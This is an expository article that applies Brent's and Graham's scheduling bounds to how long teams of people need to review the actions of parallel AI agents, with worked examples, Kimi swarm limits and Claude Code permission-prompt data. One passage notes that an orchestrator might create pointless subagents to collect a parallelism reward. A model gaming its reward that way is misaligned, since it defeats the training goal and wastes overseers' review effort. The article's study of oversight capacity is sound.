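# Brent's scheduling bound and the time people need to review many parallel AI agents

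## Work, span and Brent's theorem

Brent's theorem, from the theory of parallel computing, gives a time within which a fixed number of processors can complete a job with many parts, some of which cannot start until others have finished. Richard Brent, then at the Australian National University, published it in 1974 with arithmetic in mind. The theorem does not require the processors to be machines, and a team of people checking the work of AI agents faces a job with much the same structure.

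An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or editing files. People review those actions because some require something the agent lacks. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) lists human authority, contextual judgment and clarification of intent, and would let routine work go ahead without a person. It also warns that reviewers' judgment gets worse when approval requests come too often or under time pressure. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the extreme case, in which agents act faster and on a larger scale than their overseers can follow, and the overseers, tired of approving, come to trust outputs they no longer examine. An obvious remedy is to add reviewers, but judging how much that helps requires knowing how long a given number of people must take to review a given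 amount of agent work, and how much time one more person would save.

If reviewers are treated as processors, Brent's theorem gives an upper limit on the time a team needs. The limit is the total reviewing time divided by the number of reviewers, plus the time needed for the longest chain of reviews that must happen in order. It is not a minimum, and a good team can finish well below it. The nearest published analogy seems to be *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which models human effort using Amdahl's law, a simpler rule about speedup, but treats the agents as the processors. How far the analogy with reviewers holds depends on how closely people resemble ideal processors.

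### Two lower bounds

A review task is one unit of human checking, with a duration. A dependency graph is a diagram of the tasks, with an arrow from each task to every task that must wait for it to finish. For example, a reviewer might need to know whether an agent's first edit to a file was sound before judging the second. The arrows never form a loop, because no task on a loop could start.

The graph's work, W, is the total time one reviewer would need to do all the review tasks. Its span, S, is the total duration of the longest chain of tasks that must be done in sequence. *The Work-Span Cost Model* (Westrick, 2025), a set of lecture notes, defines both by counting instructions that take one unit of time each. Adding up durations gives the same result if every task is divided into unit-length pieces. The number of reviewers who can work at the same time is p.

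Suppose three agents, A, B and C, have each made four changes, and two people are free to review them. The reviews of any one agent's changes have to go in order. To keep the arithmetic easy, assume each review takes five minutes. There are twelve reviews, so the work W is 60 minutes. The longest chain has four reviews, so the span S is 20 minutes.

The work law is that the finishing time T is at least W/p. In T minutes, p reviewers can do at most pT minutes of reviewing, and they have W minutes to do, so pT ≥ W. Macmillan's *Scheduling Tasks*, a textbook chapter, makes the same argument with areas. Each task is a strip one unit high and as long as its duration, and the schedule is a box p units high and T long. The strips have to fit in the box, so the box's area, pT, must be at least their total area, W. Any space left over is idle time.

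The span law states that the finishing time is at least S minutes, however many reviewers there are, because the tasks on the longest chain must be done one after another.

Both laws hold, so the finishing time is at least max(W/p, S). For the three agents and two reviewers, that is max(30, 20), or 30 minutes. The work law sets this bound while p is below W/S, which is 3 here, and the span law sets it for larger p. Computer scientists call W/S the parallelism of a job, and it is the largest speedup that any number of reviewers could give over a single reviewer.

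Two reviewers can finish in 30 minutes by rotating among the agents. The table compares that schedule with two slower ones. A1 stands for the review of agent A's first change.

| Minutes | Rotating | Two agents first | Level by level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | A1, B1 | A1, B1 | A1, B1 |
| 5–10 | C1, A2 | A2, B2 | C1, idle |
| 10–15 | B2, C2 | A3, B3 | A2, B2 |
| 15–20 | A3, B3 | A4, B4 | C2, idle |
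| 20–25 | C3, A4 | C1, idle | A3, B3 |
| 25–30 | B4, C4 | C2, idle | C3, idle |
| 30–35 | finished | C3, idle | A4, B4 |
| 35–40 | finished | C4, idle | C4, idle |

### Brent's lemma

The theorem began as a helping step. Brent, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974), wanted to know how fast p processors could evaluate an expression with n variables and constants, and showed that 4 log₂ n + 10(n − 1)/p steps are enough. On the way he needed a lemma that has nothing particular to do with arithmetic. Take a computation that consists of q operations, each lasting one unit of time, and that would finish in t units if processors were plentiful. Then p processors can finish it in

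t + (q − t)/p.

The proof goes level by level. With plentiful processors, some number nᵢ of operations takes place in step i, and these numbers add up to q over the t steps. Now let only p processors do the operations of step 1, in batches of p, then those of step 2, and so on. Step i takes nᵢ/p units, rounded up to a whole number. Because nᵢ and p are themselves whole numbers, the rounding adds at most (p − 1)/p, so

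⌈nᵢ/p⌉ ≤ nᵢ/p + 1 − 1/p.

Summing this over all t steps gives at most q/p + t − t/p = t + (q − t)/p. The schedule also respects every dependency between operations. Operations in the same step cannot depend on one another, since they ran at the same time when processors were plentiful, and each step ends before the next begins.

In the language of work and span, q is W and t is S, and the lemma becomes

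T ≤ (W − S)/p + S.

Kuhn (2019), in *Parallel Algorithms*, states Brent's theorem in this form. Many courses drop the small saving and write W/p + S.

With one review as the unit, the three agents' work has four levels of three reviews each. Two reviewers need two slots per level, so they take eight slots, or 40 minutes. The formula also gives 4 + (12 − 4)/2 = 8 slots. All of the loss comes from rounding. Each level has one review left over, and while one person does it, the other waits five minutes. The last column of the table shows these four waits. The procedure is a wasteful way to run a team, because the idle reviewer could have started on A2 at minute 5.

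### Greedy schedules

A schedule is greedy if no reviewer is idle while a task is ready, meaning that its prerequisites are finished and nobody is working on it. A free reviewer may pick any ready task. The rotating schedule and the one that finishes two agents first are both greedy, but the level-by-level schedule is not.

Every greedy schedule stays within Brent's bound, whichever ready tasks the reviewers choose. Blumofe and Leiserson, in *Scheduling Multithreaded Computations by Work Stealing* (1999), call this the greedy-scheduling theorem and trace it to Brent and to earlier work by Ronald Graham. A short proof, along the lines of lecture notes from San José State University, divides time into unit slots and tasks into unit pieces. Let F be the number of slots in which all p reviewers are busy, and I the number in which at least one is idle. In a slot with an idle reviewer, the others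 must be working on every ready piece, because otherwise the idle reviewer would have taken one. Those pieces include the first piece of every longest remaining chain, so the length of the longest remaining chain falls by one unit. That length was S at the start, so I is at most S.

Next, count the reviewing. The busy slots account for pF units and each of the other slots for at least one, so pF + I ≤ W, or F ≤ (W − I)/p. The total time is then

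F + I ≤ W/p + I(1 − 1/p) ≤ W/p + S(1 − 1/p),

and the right-hand side is Brent's bound, (W − S)/p + S, written differently. In the schedule that finishes two agents first there are four five-minute slots with both reviewers busy and four with one idle. That comes to 40 minutes, exactly the bound, so nobody can improve the formula without knowing more about the graph than W and S.

*Bounding the Response Time of DAG Tasks Using Long Paths* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2022) starts from another proof, which shows where the delay comes from. The proof builds a chain backwards from the review that finishes last, each time adding the prerequisite that finished latest, until it reaches a review with no prerequisites. As soon as one review in the chain ends, the next is ready, so a greedy schedule delays it only if all p reviewers are busy with other reviews. At every moment, then, either somebody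 is working on the chain or everybody is working outside it. If the chain's length is L, working on it takes L minutes, and the periods when everybody is working outside it add up to at most (W − L)/p minutes. The total, L + (W − L)/p, is largest when L equals S, its maximum possible value. When agents A and B go first, the chain is agent C's four reviews, which wait 20 minutes while both people are busy with A and B and then take 20 minutes.

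This version of the proof allows reviews of any length. He and colleagues point out that it also holds when tasks end early, so a bound computed from maximum review times remains valid if some reviews turn out to be shorter. This is useful because a manager is more likely to know how long a review could take than how long it will take.

Brent's bound can be far above the actual time. With three reviewers for the three agents, each reviewer takes one agent and finishes in 20 minutes, but the bound is 33⅓ minutes. The formula divides the work outside the longest chain evenly among all the reviewers, but here that work is two more chains, which can't be split that way. He et al. tighten the bound by taking account of several long chains together. In their example with ten units of work, a longest path of six and two processors, the old bound is 8 units and the actual time is 7. For three agents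 and three reviewers, their inequality subtracts all three chains from the work, which leaves nothing to divide, and gives exactly 20 minutes.

### Why the sum is not a lower bound

Westrick puts the results in one line. The best possible time lies between max(W/p, S) and W/p + S, any greedy schedule falls between the best time and W/p + S, and W/p + S is itself at most twice max(W/p, S). For the three agents, in minutes:

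| Reviewers | W/p | Lower bound, max(W/p, S) | Best time | Brent's bound, (W − S)/p + S | Sum, W/p + S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 33⅓ | 40 |
| 4 | 15 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 35 |

Two reviewers can finish in less time than the sum, so it is not a lower bound. In the example the sum is 50 minutes, but rotating takes 30 and even the clumsier plan takes 40. For ideal reviewers, the sum is not a lower bound for any batch of work, because every greedy schedule finishes within Brent's bound, which is smaller than the sum by S/p. With a single reviewer, the sum is 80 minutes for a job that takes 60.

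Adding S to W/p is an error because it counts the minutes spent on the longest chain twice. W already includes those minutes, and while one person works through the chain, the others do the remaining work.

Half the sum of W/p and S is a valid lower bound, because the average of two numbers never exceeds the larger. For two reviewers, this gives 25 minutes. The bound is weaker than max(W/p, S), but it shows that the full sum is a reasonable rough estimate, because the best time is always between half the sum and the full sum.

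The sum is most accurate when no other work can start until the long chain is finished, as when a sequence of checks on a shared design must come before many small independent reviews. One person then works for almost S minutes while the rest of the team waits, and afterwards the team divides up the remaining work. Amdahl's law describes this situation. The total time is close to Brent's bound but still less than the sum.

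Blumofe and Leiserson correctly describe W/p + S as an upper bound that is "the sum of two lower bounds", but a reader in a hurry may remember only "lower bounds" and get the direction wrong. *Pauli Decomposition by Character Theory* (2026), a paper on an algorithm for quantum computing, makes a related mistake. It states the inequality correctly but calls it a "usable ceiling" on parallelism and infers that it limits the speedup on two workers to 1.997. Speedup is the time on one worker divided by the time on several, so an upper limit on time is a lower limit on speedup. A greedy scheduler would achieve a speedup of at least 1.997, and the work law sets the upper limit at 2. The mistake makes little difference there because the span is under two milliseconds and the work is nearly three seconds, but it would matter much more where chains are long. For two reviewers and three agents, the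 same reasoning would cap the speedup at 60/50, or 1.2, although rotating achieves 2.

In 1974, Brent correctly gave the larger of log₂ n and (n − 1)/p as a lower bound on the time needed to evaluate the hardest expressions with n variables on p processors. He also showed that his own method takes at most 14 times this bound.

### Graham's bound, and the reviewer who slows things down

Eight years before Brent, Graham's *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies* (1966) examined how much a bad task order can delay completion. In its model, tasks are ranked in a priority list. A processor that becomes free takes the first ready task on the list and works on it without interruption, or waits if none is ready. Graham proved that, with p processors, no list takes more than 2 − 1/p times as long as the best one.

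The result follows directly from Brent's bound. Let OPT be the best possible time. Both W/p and S are at most OPT, so W/p + (1 − 1/p)S is at most (2 − 1/p)OPT. For two reviewers the factor is 1.5. The ratio in the three-agent example is lower, at 40/30, but a smaller case of Graham's reaches 1.5. Suppose two processors have two one-unit tasks and one two-unit task, with no dependencies. The work takes 2 units if one processor starts the long task immediately, and 3 if the two short tasks go first.

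Finding the best order is NP-complete in general, according to Macmillan's chapter, so a fast method for large cases is very unlikely. Graham considered a quick rule, which is to start whichever ready task heads the longest unfinished chain. For the three agents, this produces the rotating schedule. The rule's worst-case guarantee is not much better than that of an arbitrary list, but if there are no dependencies it improves greatly, to at most 4/3 − 1/(3p) times the optimum, or 7/6 for two reviewers.

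Graham's paper is best known for its anomalies, in which an apparent improvement delays the finish. Harvey Mudd College's slides *Scheduling Anomalies* work through an example with nine tasks, which can be treated as reviews. Review 1 takes 3 minutes; reviews 2, 3 and 4 take 2 minutes each; reviews 5 to 8 take 4 minutes each; and review 9 takes 9 minutes. Review 9 has to wait for review 1, and reviews 5 to 8 have to wait for review 4. The reviews are listed in numerical order.

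With three reviewers, reviews 1, 2 and 3 start at minute 0, and review 4 starts at minute 2. When review 1 ends at minute 3, review 4 is still under way, so reviews 5 to 8 are not ready. The free reviewer starts review 9 instead, which runs until minute 12. The other two reviewers finish the four-minute reviews by then, so the team finishes at minute 12.

With a fourth reviewer, review 4 starts at once and ends at minute 2, which allows reviews 5 to 8 to start earlier than before. They come before review 9 in the list, so the four reviewers take them first, and nobody is free again until minute 6. Review 9 then runs from minute 6 to minute 15, so the team finishes three minutes later than it did with three reviewers.

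Shortening tasks or removing dependencies can delay the finish, just as hiring can. Macmillan's chapter shows that with the original three workers, cutting one unit from every task moves the finish from 12 to 13, and removing every dependency moves it to 16.

This is consistent with the bounds. The work in the nine-review case is 34 minutes and the span is 12, so Brent's bound for four reviewers is 17½ minutes, and the actual time of 15 is within it. Adding a reviewer never raises the lower bound or Brent's bound, but it can raise the time that a particular list produces between them. Graham also showed that going from n processors to n′ multiplies the time by at most 1 + (n − 1)/n′, whatever lists are used. For going from three to four, that limit is 1.5. He added that after adding processors, one can always choose a new list that finishes no later than before. In the nine-review case, moving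 review 9 to the top of the list lets the four reviewers finish at minute 12. That equals the span, so more reviewers could not shorten the time further.

### What the proofs assume

Macmillan's chapter allows the processors to be "machines, humans, or robots", and its own example is a crew of house builders with identical skills. The proofs carry over to people on the same terms. Those terms are strict:

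- Reviewers are interchangeable. Any of them can take any task, and it takes each of them the same time.
- Each review has a fixed duration, or at least a fixed maximum, which does not depend on the hour or on the length of the queue.
- Switching from one agent's work to another's takes no time, and neither does talking to a colleague. Brent is explicit that he ignores the time for fetching data, storing results and communicating between processors.
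- Reviews contain no errors. Nobody has to repeat one, and a rejected change creates no further work.
- There is one batch. Nothing new arrives while the team is busy, and the agents themselves add no delay between one review and the next.

Some of these assumptions matter even in the small example. In the rotating schedule, neither reviewer looks at the same agent twice in a row. If each switch to another agent took an assumed two minutes, each person's five switches would add ten minutes, and the rotation would take 40. Finishing two agents first would take 42, only two minutes longer. In a better plan, one person reviews all of A and then the second half of C, while the other reviews the first half of C and then all of B. Without switching time, this also takes 30 minutes, and each person switches only once. But agent C passes from one reviewer to the other halfway through, and the plan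 assumes that this handover takes no time.

Garey and Graham (1975), in *Bounds for Multiprocessor Scheduling with Resource Constraints*, restate the factor 2 − 1/p as the best possible when tasks compete only for processors, and show that it gets worse when tasks also compete for other limited resources. For reviewers, such a resource might be the only test machine where they can rerun an agent's commands.

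The proofs do not assume that the dependency graph is known in advance. The San José notes stress that a scheduler has to work online, without knowing when new tasks will appear or current ones will end, and a greedy schedule needs only a list of the tasks that are ready now. A team can therefore stay within Brent's bound without knowing what the agents will do next. Calculating the bound requires W and S, but the team can measure both afterwards from the completed graph.

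Choosing well among the ready tasks is harder without that knowledge. At minute 5, a reviewer who has just finished A1 can see that A2 and C1 are both ready, but has no reason to choose C1 without knowing that three more reviews must wait for it.

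## From agent actions to review tasks: Kimi's agent swarm

Brent's bound applies to a graph of review tasks, but an agent system produces a record of actions. Turning the record into the graph takes care, because actions that had to happen in a certain order do not always need to be reviewed in that order. Kimi, a family of AI models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a convenient example because it can run as a large swarm of agents, and Moonshot has published the swarm's size limits and a formula for its longest chain of steps.

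### The swarm and its critical steps

In an agent swarm, a main agent, called the orchestrator, splits a task into parts and creates subagents to work on them at the same time. Moonshot AI introduced its swarm with the model Kimi K2.5 on January 27, 2026, and announced limits of 100 subagents and 1,500 steps. A step is roughly one use of a tool such as a search engine. With K2.6, released on April 20, Moonshot raised the limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. By August the swarm ran on a newer model, Kimi K3, but Moonshot's help page *Agent Swarm* still listed the same limits. In one example on that page, the orchestrator created 300 subagents to find the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches.

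The orchestrator decides during the run how many subagents to create and what each should do, so nobody can draw the full dependency graph beforehand. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well language models manage swarms, includes these decisions in its definition of a swarm.

Moonshot trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning and left the subagents unchanged. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report, describes two ways this could go wrong. The orchestrator might fall back on a single agent, or it might create a crowd of pointless subagents to collect the reward for parallelism. Moonshot's remedy was partly a matter of rewards and partly a matter of what it counted. Instead of limiting the total number of steps, it limited the "critical steps":

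critical steps = Σₜ (mₜ + maxᵢ aₜ,ᵢ).

The sum is over the stages of the run. In stage t, the main agent takes mₜ steps, usually one, and the i-th subagent takes aₜ,ᵢ steps. Of the subagents, only the longest-running one counts, because the stage lasts until it finishes.

Suppose the main agent uses one step to create three subagents, which take 10, 12 and 30 steps, and one more step to write up the results. The run has 54 steps, of which 1 + 30 + 1 = 32 are critical. Adding a fourth subagent that takes 20 steps would leave the number of critical steps at 32, but dividing the 30-step job equally between two subagents would cut it to 17.

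Critical steps measure the span of the agents' actions, assuming that each stage waits for everything in the previous stage. This can overstate the true dependencies. For example, two stages might have two subagents each. The first two subagents take 30 and 5 steps. In the second stage, the subagent that needs the 30-step result takes 5 steps, and the one that needs the 5-step result takes 30. The formula counts 60 subagent steps, although each chain has only 35. A system that started each subagent as soon as its own inputs were ready could finish sooner. The formula also gives a long download the same weight as a quick search, so it is only a rough guide to time.

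Moonshot tested the swarm on WideSearch, a benchmark of searches that require collecting many separate facts. A single agent took 3 to 4.5 times as long as the swarm to reach a given score. As the target score rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time grew from about 1.8 to more than 7 times a reference time, while the swarm's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* reports that the swarm took about 40% fewer critical steps than an agent that discards its history when its memory fills up.

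A speedup of 4.5 is modest for a system with up to 100 subagents. Long chains of dependent steps are one likely reason. Another is that a swarm does more total work than a single agent, and Moonshot warns customers that a swarm task uses several times as many credits as an ordinary one. For reviewers, the extra work may matter more than the speed, because somebody may have to read what a subagent did even if it was off the longest chain and didn't delay the answer.

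### Shorter chains and more to read

Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish latency, the length of the longest path through the graph of agent calls, from cost, the sum over all the calls. They trained an orchestrator with a latency penalty that falls mainly on calls on or near the longest path, and added a small model that stops a run when further calls seem unnecessary. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, their system averaged 11.7 seconds per problem, against 32.3 seconds for the fastest of three other trained systems. The cost also fell by more than half.

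Parallel execution does not always work so well. In *A Two-Tier Perspective on Inference-Time Parallelism in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Xu, Tian and Jiang (2026) added it to an existing agent system and tested the result on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general assistants. On medium-difficulty tasks, their default settings cut the average time from 320 to 262 seconds but nearly doubled the amount of text the models processed, partly because the system makes three complete attempts at each task. They also found that more aggressive parallelism did not necessarily give better results.

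So a fall in latency isn't evidence that reviewers have less to do. To measure the review work, we have to count all the actions. We also have to find out which actions depend on others to know how far the work can be divided.

### When one action depends on another

The most obvious link between agent calls is data. Shi and colleagues draw an arrow from one call to another whenever the second takes the first's output as input. Files also create links, since an agent that edits a file affects every agent that later reads it, even if the two never exchange a message. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) quotes instructions that tell a coding agent to give subagents separate parts of the code, to run them in parallel when those parts do not overlap, and to pick out the tasks that are "immediate blockers on the critical path".

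Computer scientists have a standard way of reasoning about such links. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, considered separate processes that communicate by sending messages, and defined when one event "happened before" another:

- If two events belong to the same process, the earlier one happened before the later one.
- The sending of a message happened before its receipt.
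- If a happened before b, and b happened before c, then a happened before c.

Two events are concurrent if these rules connect them in neither direction, whatever their clock times. This applies to a swarm if we treat each agent as a process, and writing a file that another agent later reads as sending a message.

Lamport explains in his note on the paper that, under this relation, one event precedes another exactly when it *can* causally affect it. For example, if an agent looks up an exchange rate and then corrects a spelling mistake, the first rule puts the lookup before the correction, even though the correction would have been the same without it. This caution is sensible for agents built on language models, because what an agent has read usually stays in its working memory and could influence any later step.

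Time order is a much worse guide to dependence across different agents. A swarm of 100 subagents that never communicated could produce 1,500 steps, which someone could then sort by timestamp. If they assumed that each step depended on the one before, the span would be 1,500 steps, equal to the work, and a second reviewer would save no time.

Logs can also omit real links. A log might show that one agent wrote a file but not which agents read it. One subagent might install a program that makes another's test pass. A person might read the first agent's output and then give the second agent new instructions, and the log would contain the instructions but not the reason for them. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *SquidAgent* that a language model drawing up a task graph also tends to leave out links. It includes the explicit dependencies but overlooks shared assumptions, such as naming conventions,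 formatting and design decisions.

Kimi's design makes some links harder to trace. Each subagent keeps its own working memory and returns only selected results, so the orchestrator's record may contain a conclusion without the web page that led to it. A reviewer therefore also needs the subagents' records. When Moonshot introduced the swarm, it announced plans to let subagents communicate directly. These messages would add links between subagents in the same stage, and the formula for critical steps has no term for them.

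Even for one task, the graph depends on how the main agent delegates. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) compares runs in which an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol had to reproduce an existing program. When the main agent was allowed, but not told, to delegate, it sent subagents to probe the original program and wrote the code itself in one long chain of actions. When it was told to parallelize the work, the subagents wrote separate modules in several chains of actions, which met at the end when the main agent integrated the modules.

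An arrow that does not belong in the graph makes a reviewer wait for no reason. A missing arrow is more serious, because it makes the span look shorter than it is and may lead a reviewer to judge an action without seeing what caused it.

### Where the reviews go

Suppose action B depends on action A. Whether the review of B must wait for the review of A depends mostly on when people review them.

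The strictest arrangement puts a gate before every action, where the agent must wait for a person's approval. If action B depends on action A, the agent cannot propose B until A has been approved and run, so B must be reviewed after A. A chain of 150 dependent actions therefore requires 150 reviews in sequence, and it is doubtful that people would stay equally careful throughout.

Gates between stages are looser. Agents work freely within a stage, and the next stage starts only when people have reviewed everything in the previous one. In a Kimi run, these gates fit naturally where all the subagents in a stage have reported back. Reviewers can check a stage's actions in any order, and can start while other subagents are still working. The longest chain of reviews then has one review per stage instead of one per dependent action. But a bad action can affect the rest of its stage before anyone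 reviews it.

In after-the-fact review, people check the record of what the agents did, after any harm has happened. All the records already exist, so the order of the actions doesn't limit the order of the reviews. If no review needs the result of another, the span is the longest single review.

Some reviews still depend on each other after the gates are removed, such as those of two successive edits to the same file, because the dependence comes from the reviewer's judgement and not from the agent having to wait. A conditional verdict can get around this. One person concludes that the second edit is correct provided the first is, another checks the first, and somebody combines the two verdicts. This works if the condition is easy to state. If a reviewer has to understand the first edit just to see what the second does, they will have to read both. The team then does more total work in return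 for a shorter chain of reviews, which may still be worthwhile if it has plenty of reviewers.

### A bound that includes the agents' time

With gates, agents and people wait for each other, so the chain has to include both agent actions and reviews. Research on critical paths in multi-agent systems has mostly concerned the agents' time. A small extension of the proof for greedy schedules gives the bound for a mixture of agents and reviewers.

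Suppose there are enough agents for every action to start as soon as it is allowed to, and p reviewers, none of whom is idle while a review is ready. As before, W is the total review time. Let C be the length of the longest chain when agent time and review time both count. The finishing time T then satisfies

max(W/p, C) ≤ T ≤ W/p + C.

The lower bound combines the work law and the span law, with agent time now counted in the chain.

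The upper bound follows from tracing a chain back from the action or review that finishes last, as in the proof for greedy schedules. An agent action in the chain starts as soon as it is ready, and a review waits only while all p reviewers are busy with other reviews. The actions and reviews in the chain take at most C minutes, and the waiting adds at most W/p minutes in total.

Counting only the reviews outside the chain, instead of all of W, gives a slightly better bound. If the traced chain contains r minutes of reviewing, the waiting lasts at most (W − r)/p minutes. When the agents take no time, this version of the bound becomes Brent's.

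The assumption of unlimited agents fails if a run needs more subagents at once than the system permits, which is 300 for Kimi. C is also hard to know in advance. Lin and colleagues asked a language model to predict how long 59 subtasks would take, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual times was only 0.16. For output length, the correlation was 0.77. A team that wants C in minutes would do better to time past runs than to ask the agents.

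### A run with 1,500 reviews

This example uses K2.5's limit of 1,500 steps and assumes that each step needs a one-minute review and that the longest chain has 150 steps. The limits don't determine the chain's length. It would have about 15 steps if 100 subagents shared the work equally in a single stage, and all 1,500 if each stage had only one subagent. One person would need 25 hours to review all the steps, or nearly 67 hours at K2.6's limit of 4,000 steps.

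The table ignores agent time. For the gates between stages it assumes ten stages with 150 actions each. All times are in minutes.

| Reviewers | Gate before every action: lower bound | Gate before every action: Brent's bound | Gates between ten stages: best time | After the fact: best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 5 | 300 | 420 | 300 | 300 |
| 10 | 150 | 285 | 150 | 150 |
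| 20 | 150 | 217½ | 80 | 75 |
| 50 | 150 | 177 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 | 150 | 163½ | 20 | 15 |

Five reviewers need between 300 and 420 minutes when there is a gate before every action. Both extremes are possible if the 1,350 actions outside the chain are independent of it and of one another. If all five people review those actions first, they take 270 minutes, and then one person spends 150 minutes on the chain while the other four wait, for a total of 420. If one person follows the chain from the start, the other four complete 600 reviews in the 150 minutes this takes. All five then review the remaining 750 actions in another 150 minutes, for a total of 300.

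The two-hour difference comes entirely from the order of the queue. An orchestrator that already sorts its tasks into blockers and side tasks could help by passing those labels to the reviewers.

With more than ten reviewers, the chain sets the lower bound, so adding an eleventh cannot reduce the minimum below 150 minutes. If each action also takes an assumed 30 seconds to run, the combined chain of agent and review time is 225 minutes long and already sets the lower bound with seven reviewers. For five reviewers, the minimum is still 300 minutes, but the upper bound W/p + C rises to 525 minutes.

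Twenty people reviewing after the run could finish in 75 minutes. With gates before every action, reviews would take at least 150 minutes, however many people there were. With gates only between the ten stages, 20 people would need 80 minutes. The extra five minutes come from rounding, because each stage has 150 one-minute reviews, which take 20 people eight minutes, with some of them idle in the last minute. On these assumptions, a team of up to 50 people would lose very little time by reviewing between stages instead of at the end, and it could stop the run after any stage. The agents would lose more time because they would wait through each round of reviews.

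### What it costs to read separately

The figure of 75 minutes assumes that twenty people can open the record at twenty different places and understand what they see. Lin and colleagues studied the same difficulty among agents. Parallel agent systems, they observe, often run slower than a single agent, and they attribute this to two costs that a single agent avoids. Each worker has to rebuild context that the orchestrator already has, which they call the re-exploration cost. Somebody then has to reconcile the workers' inconsistent results, which is the alignment cost. Running a group of tasks in parallel saves time only if

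longest task + re-exploration + alignment < sum of all the tasks.

Their system, SquidAgent, starts every worker from a copy of the orchestrator's session, so the worker already has the context. It also writes down shared conventions before the parallel work begins. It runs tasks in parallel only when it estimates that doing them in sequence would take more than 1.9 times as long. Across nine writing, planning and coding tasks, it was on average 2.6 times as fast as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When Lin and colleagues removed one feature at a time on four of the tasks, output fell from 42.9 to 30.9 words per second without the copied sessions, a loss of 28%, and to 32.6 without the shared conventions.

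One of the nine tasks was a mathematics reference with six chapters and four appendices full of cross-references. Writing the appendices in parallel gave 34 to 41 words per second over the whole task, and writing them one after another gave 45 to 51. The explicit graph allowed the appendices to be written in parallel, but they had too much in common for this to be faster.

People cannot start from a copy of a colleague's memory. The nearest substitute is a written briefing, which everyone has to read. Suppose each reader needs 30 minutes to learn what the run was for and how the orchestrator divided it, so that no team, however large, can finish in less than that. Twenty readers then finish in 105 minutes instead of 75, and a hundred finish in 45 instead of 15. Their combined time rises from 1,500 minutes to 2,100 for twenty readers and 4,500 for a hundred.

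How the team divides the record can matter even more. Suppose instead that the run had 100 subagents with 15 actions each, and that a reader needs three minutes to understand a subagent's assignment. If one person reads everything a subagent did, at one minute per action, each subagent takes 18 minutes and twenty readers finish in 90. If the team divides up the actions so that no reader gets two from the same subagent, reading the assignment each time raises each review from one minute to four, and the team needs 300 minutes. That equals the minimum for five reviewers with a gate before every action.

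Keeping each subagent's record together raises the longest single review from 1 minute to 18, but this limits the finishing time only for teams of more than 100. Two readers who each review one subagent may also fail to notice that both subagents relied on the same false web page. To catch such links, the readers have to meet and compare notes after they finish, which adds an assumed 20 minutes to the finishing time however many people attend.

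## Approving each action before it runs: permission prompts in coding agents

When a coding agent uses permission prompts, it displays a command or an edit and waits for a person to approve or refuse it. Claude Code worked this way by default on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans until August 2026. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent asked before running commands or changing files, but not before reading or searching them. Users could also write rules that let chosen commands run without a prompt.

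The prompts in a session tend to form a chain, whose length includes the agent's running time and the time the person takes to notice that the agent has stopped and decide whether to approve the action. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says the drawback of the old default was that a user could not start a large task and walk away.

Suppose a task raises 40 prompts in sequence. The person takes three minutes to notice each one, because they are reading email or making coffee, and then 20 seconds to judge it. Each prompt delays the agent by 200 seconds, and all 40 delay it by about 2 hours 13 minutes. The person spends 13 minutes 20 seconds of that time judging the prompts, and the other two hours pass before they notice them.

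The work W here is 13⅓ minutes, but the chain is at least ten times as long. With the only reviewer in another room, the schedule is no longer greedy. The simplest way to account for this is to add the noticing time to each link of the chain, which lengthens the chain without adding to W. A colleague who shares the prompts but is just as slow to notice them therefore saves no time. Judging twice as fast would save less than seven minutes, whereas noticing each prompt after one minute instead of three would save 80. If the agent could safely group its actions so that the person judged ten at a time, there would be four waits instead of 40, and the total would fall to about 25 minutes.

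### What people do with the prompts

Users approve most permission prompts. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of them, and later reported 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate does not by itself show that users review carelessly, because most commands are routine and a careful reviewer would approve them too. The comparison with plans is stronger evidence, because users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole pieces of work.

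Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Some rules are very broad. For instance, a rule that allows any Python command allows almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

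Users approve actions automatically more often as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops, and the median is about 45 seconds.) Anthropic interprets both trends as a shift in strategy from approving each action to watching and stepping in, and argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters.

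That may be right, but the interruption figures only weakly support it. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing a prompt and has less need to interrupt, so some rise would follow just from no longer approving each action. About 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* treats the same rise as small.

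For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, most of them experienced programmers and 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They gave it small tasks, at most glanced at the log, and became suspicious when a run took unusually long. The form of oversight they discussed most was reviewing the finished code. Some were strict about this, including one who said he read and approved every line. Several said they had to start the review again after each correction, because an agent asked to fix one thing may change others. In Brent's terms, a rejected change adds work to the end of the chain in the task graph. Three rounds of a 20-minute review take an hour, and adding a second reviewer does not let the third round start early.

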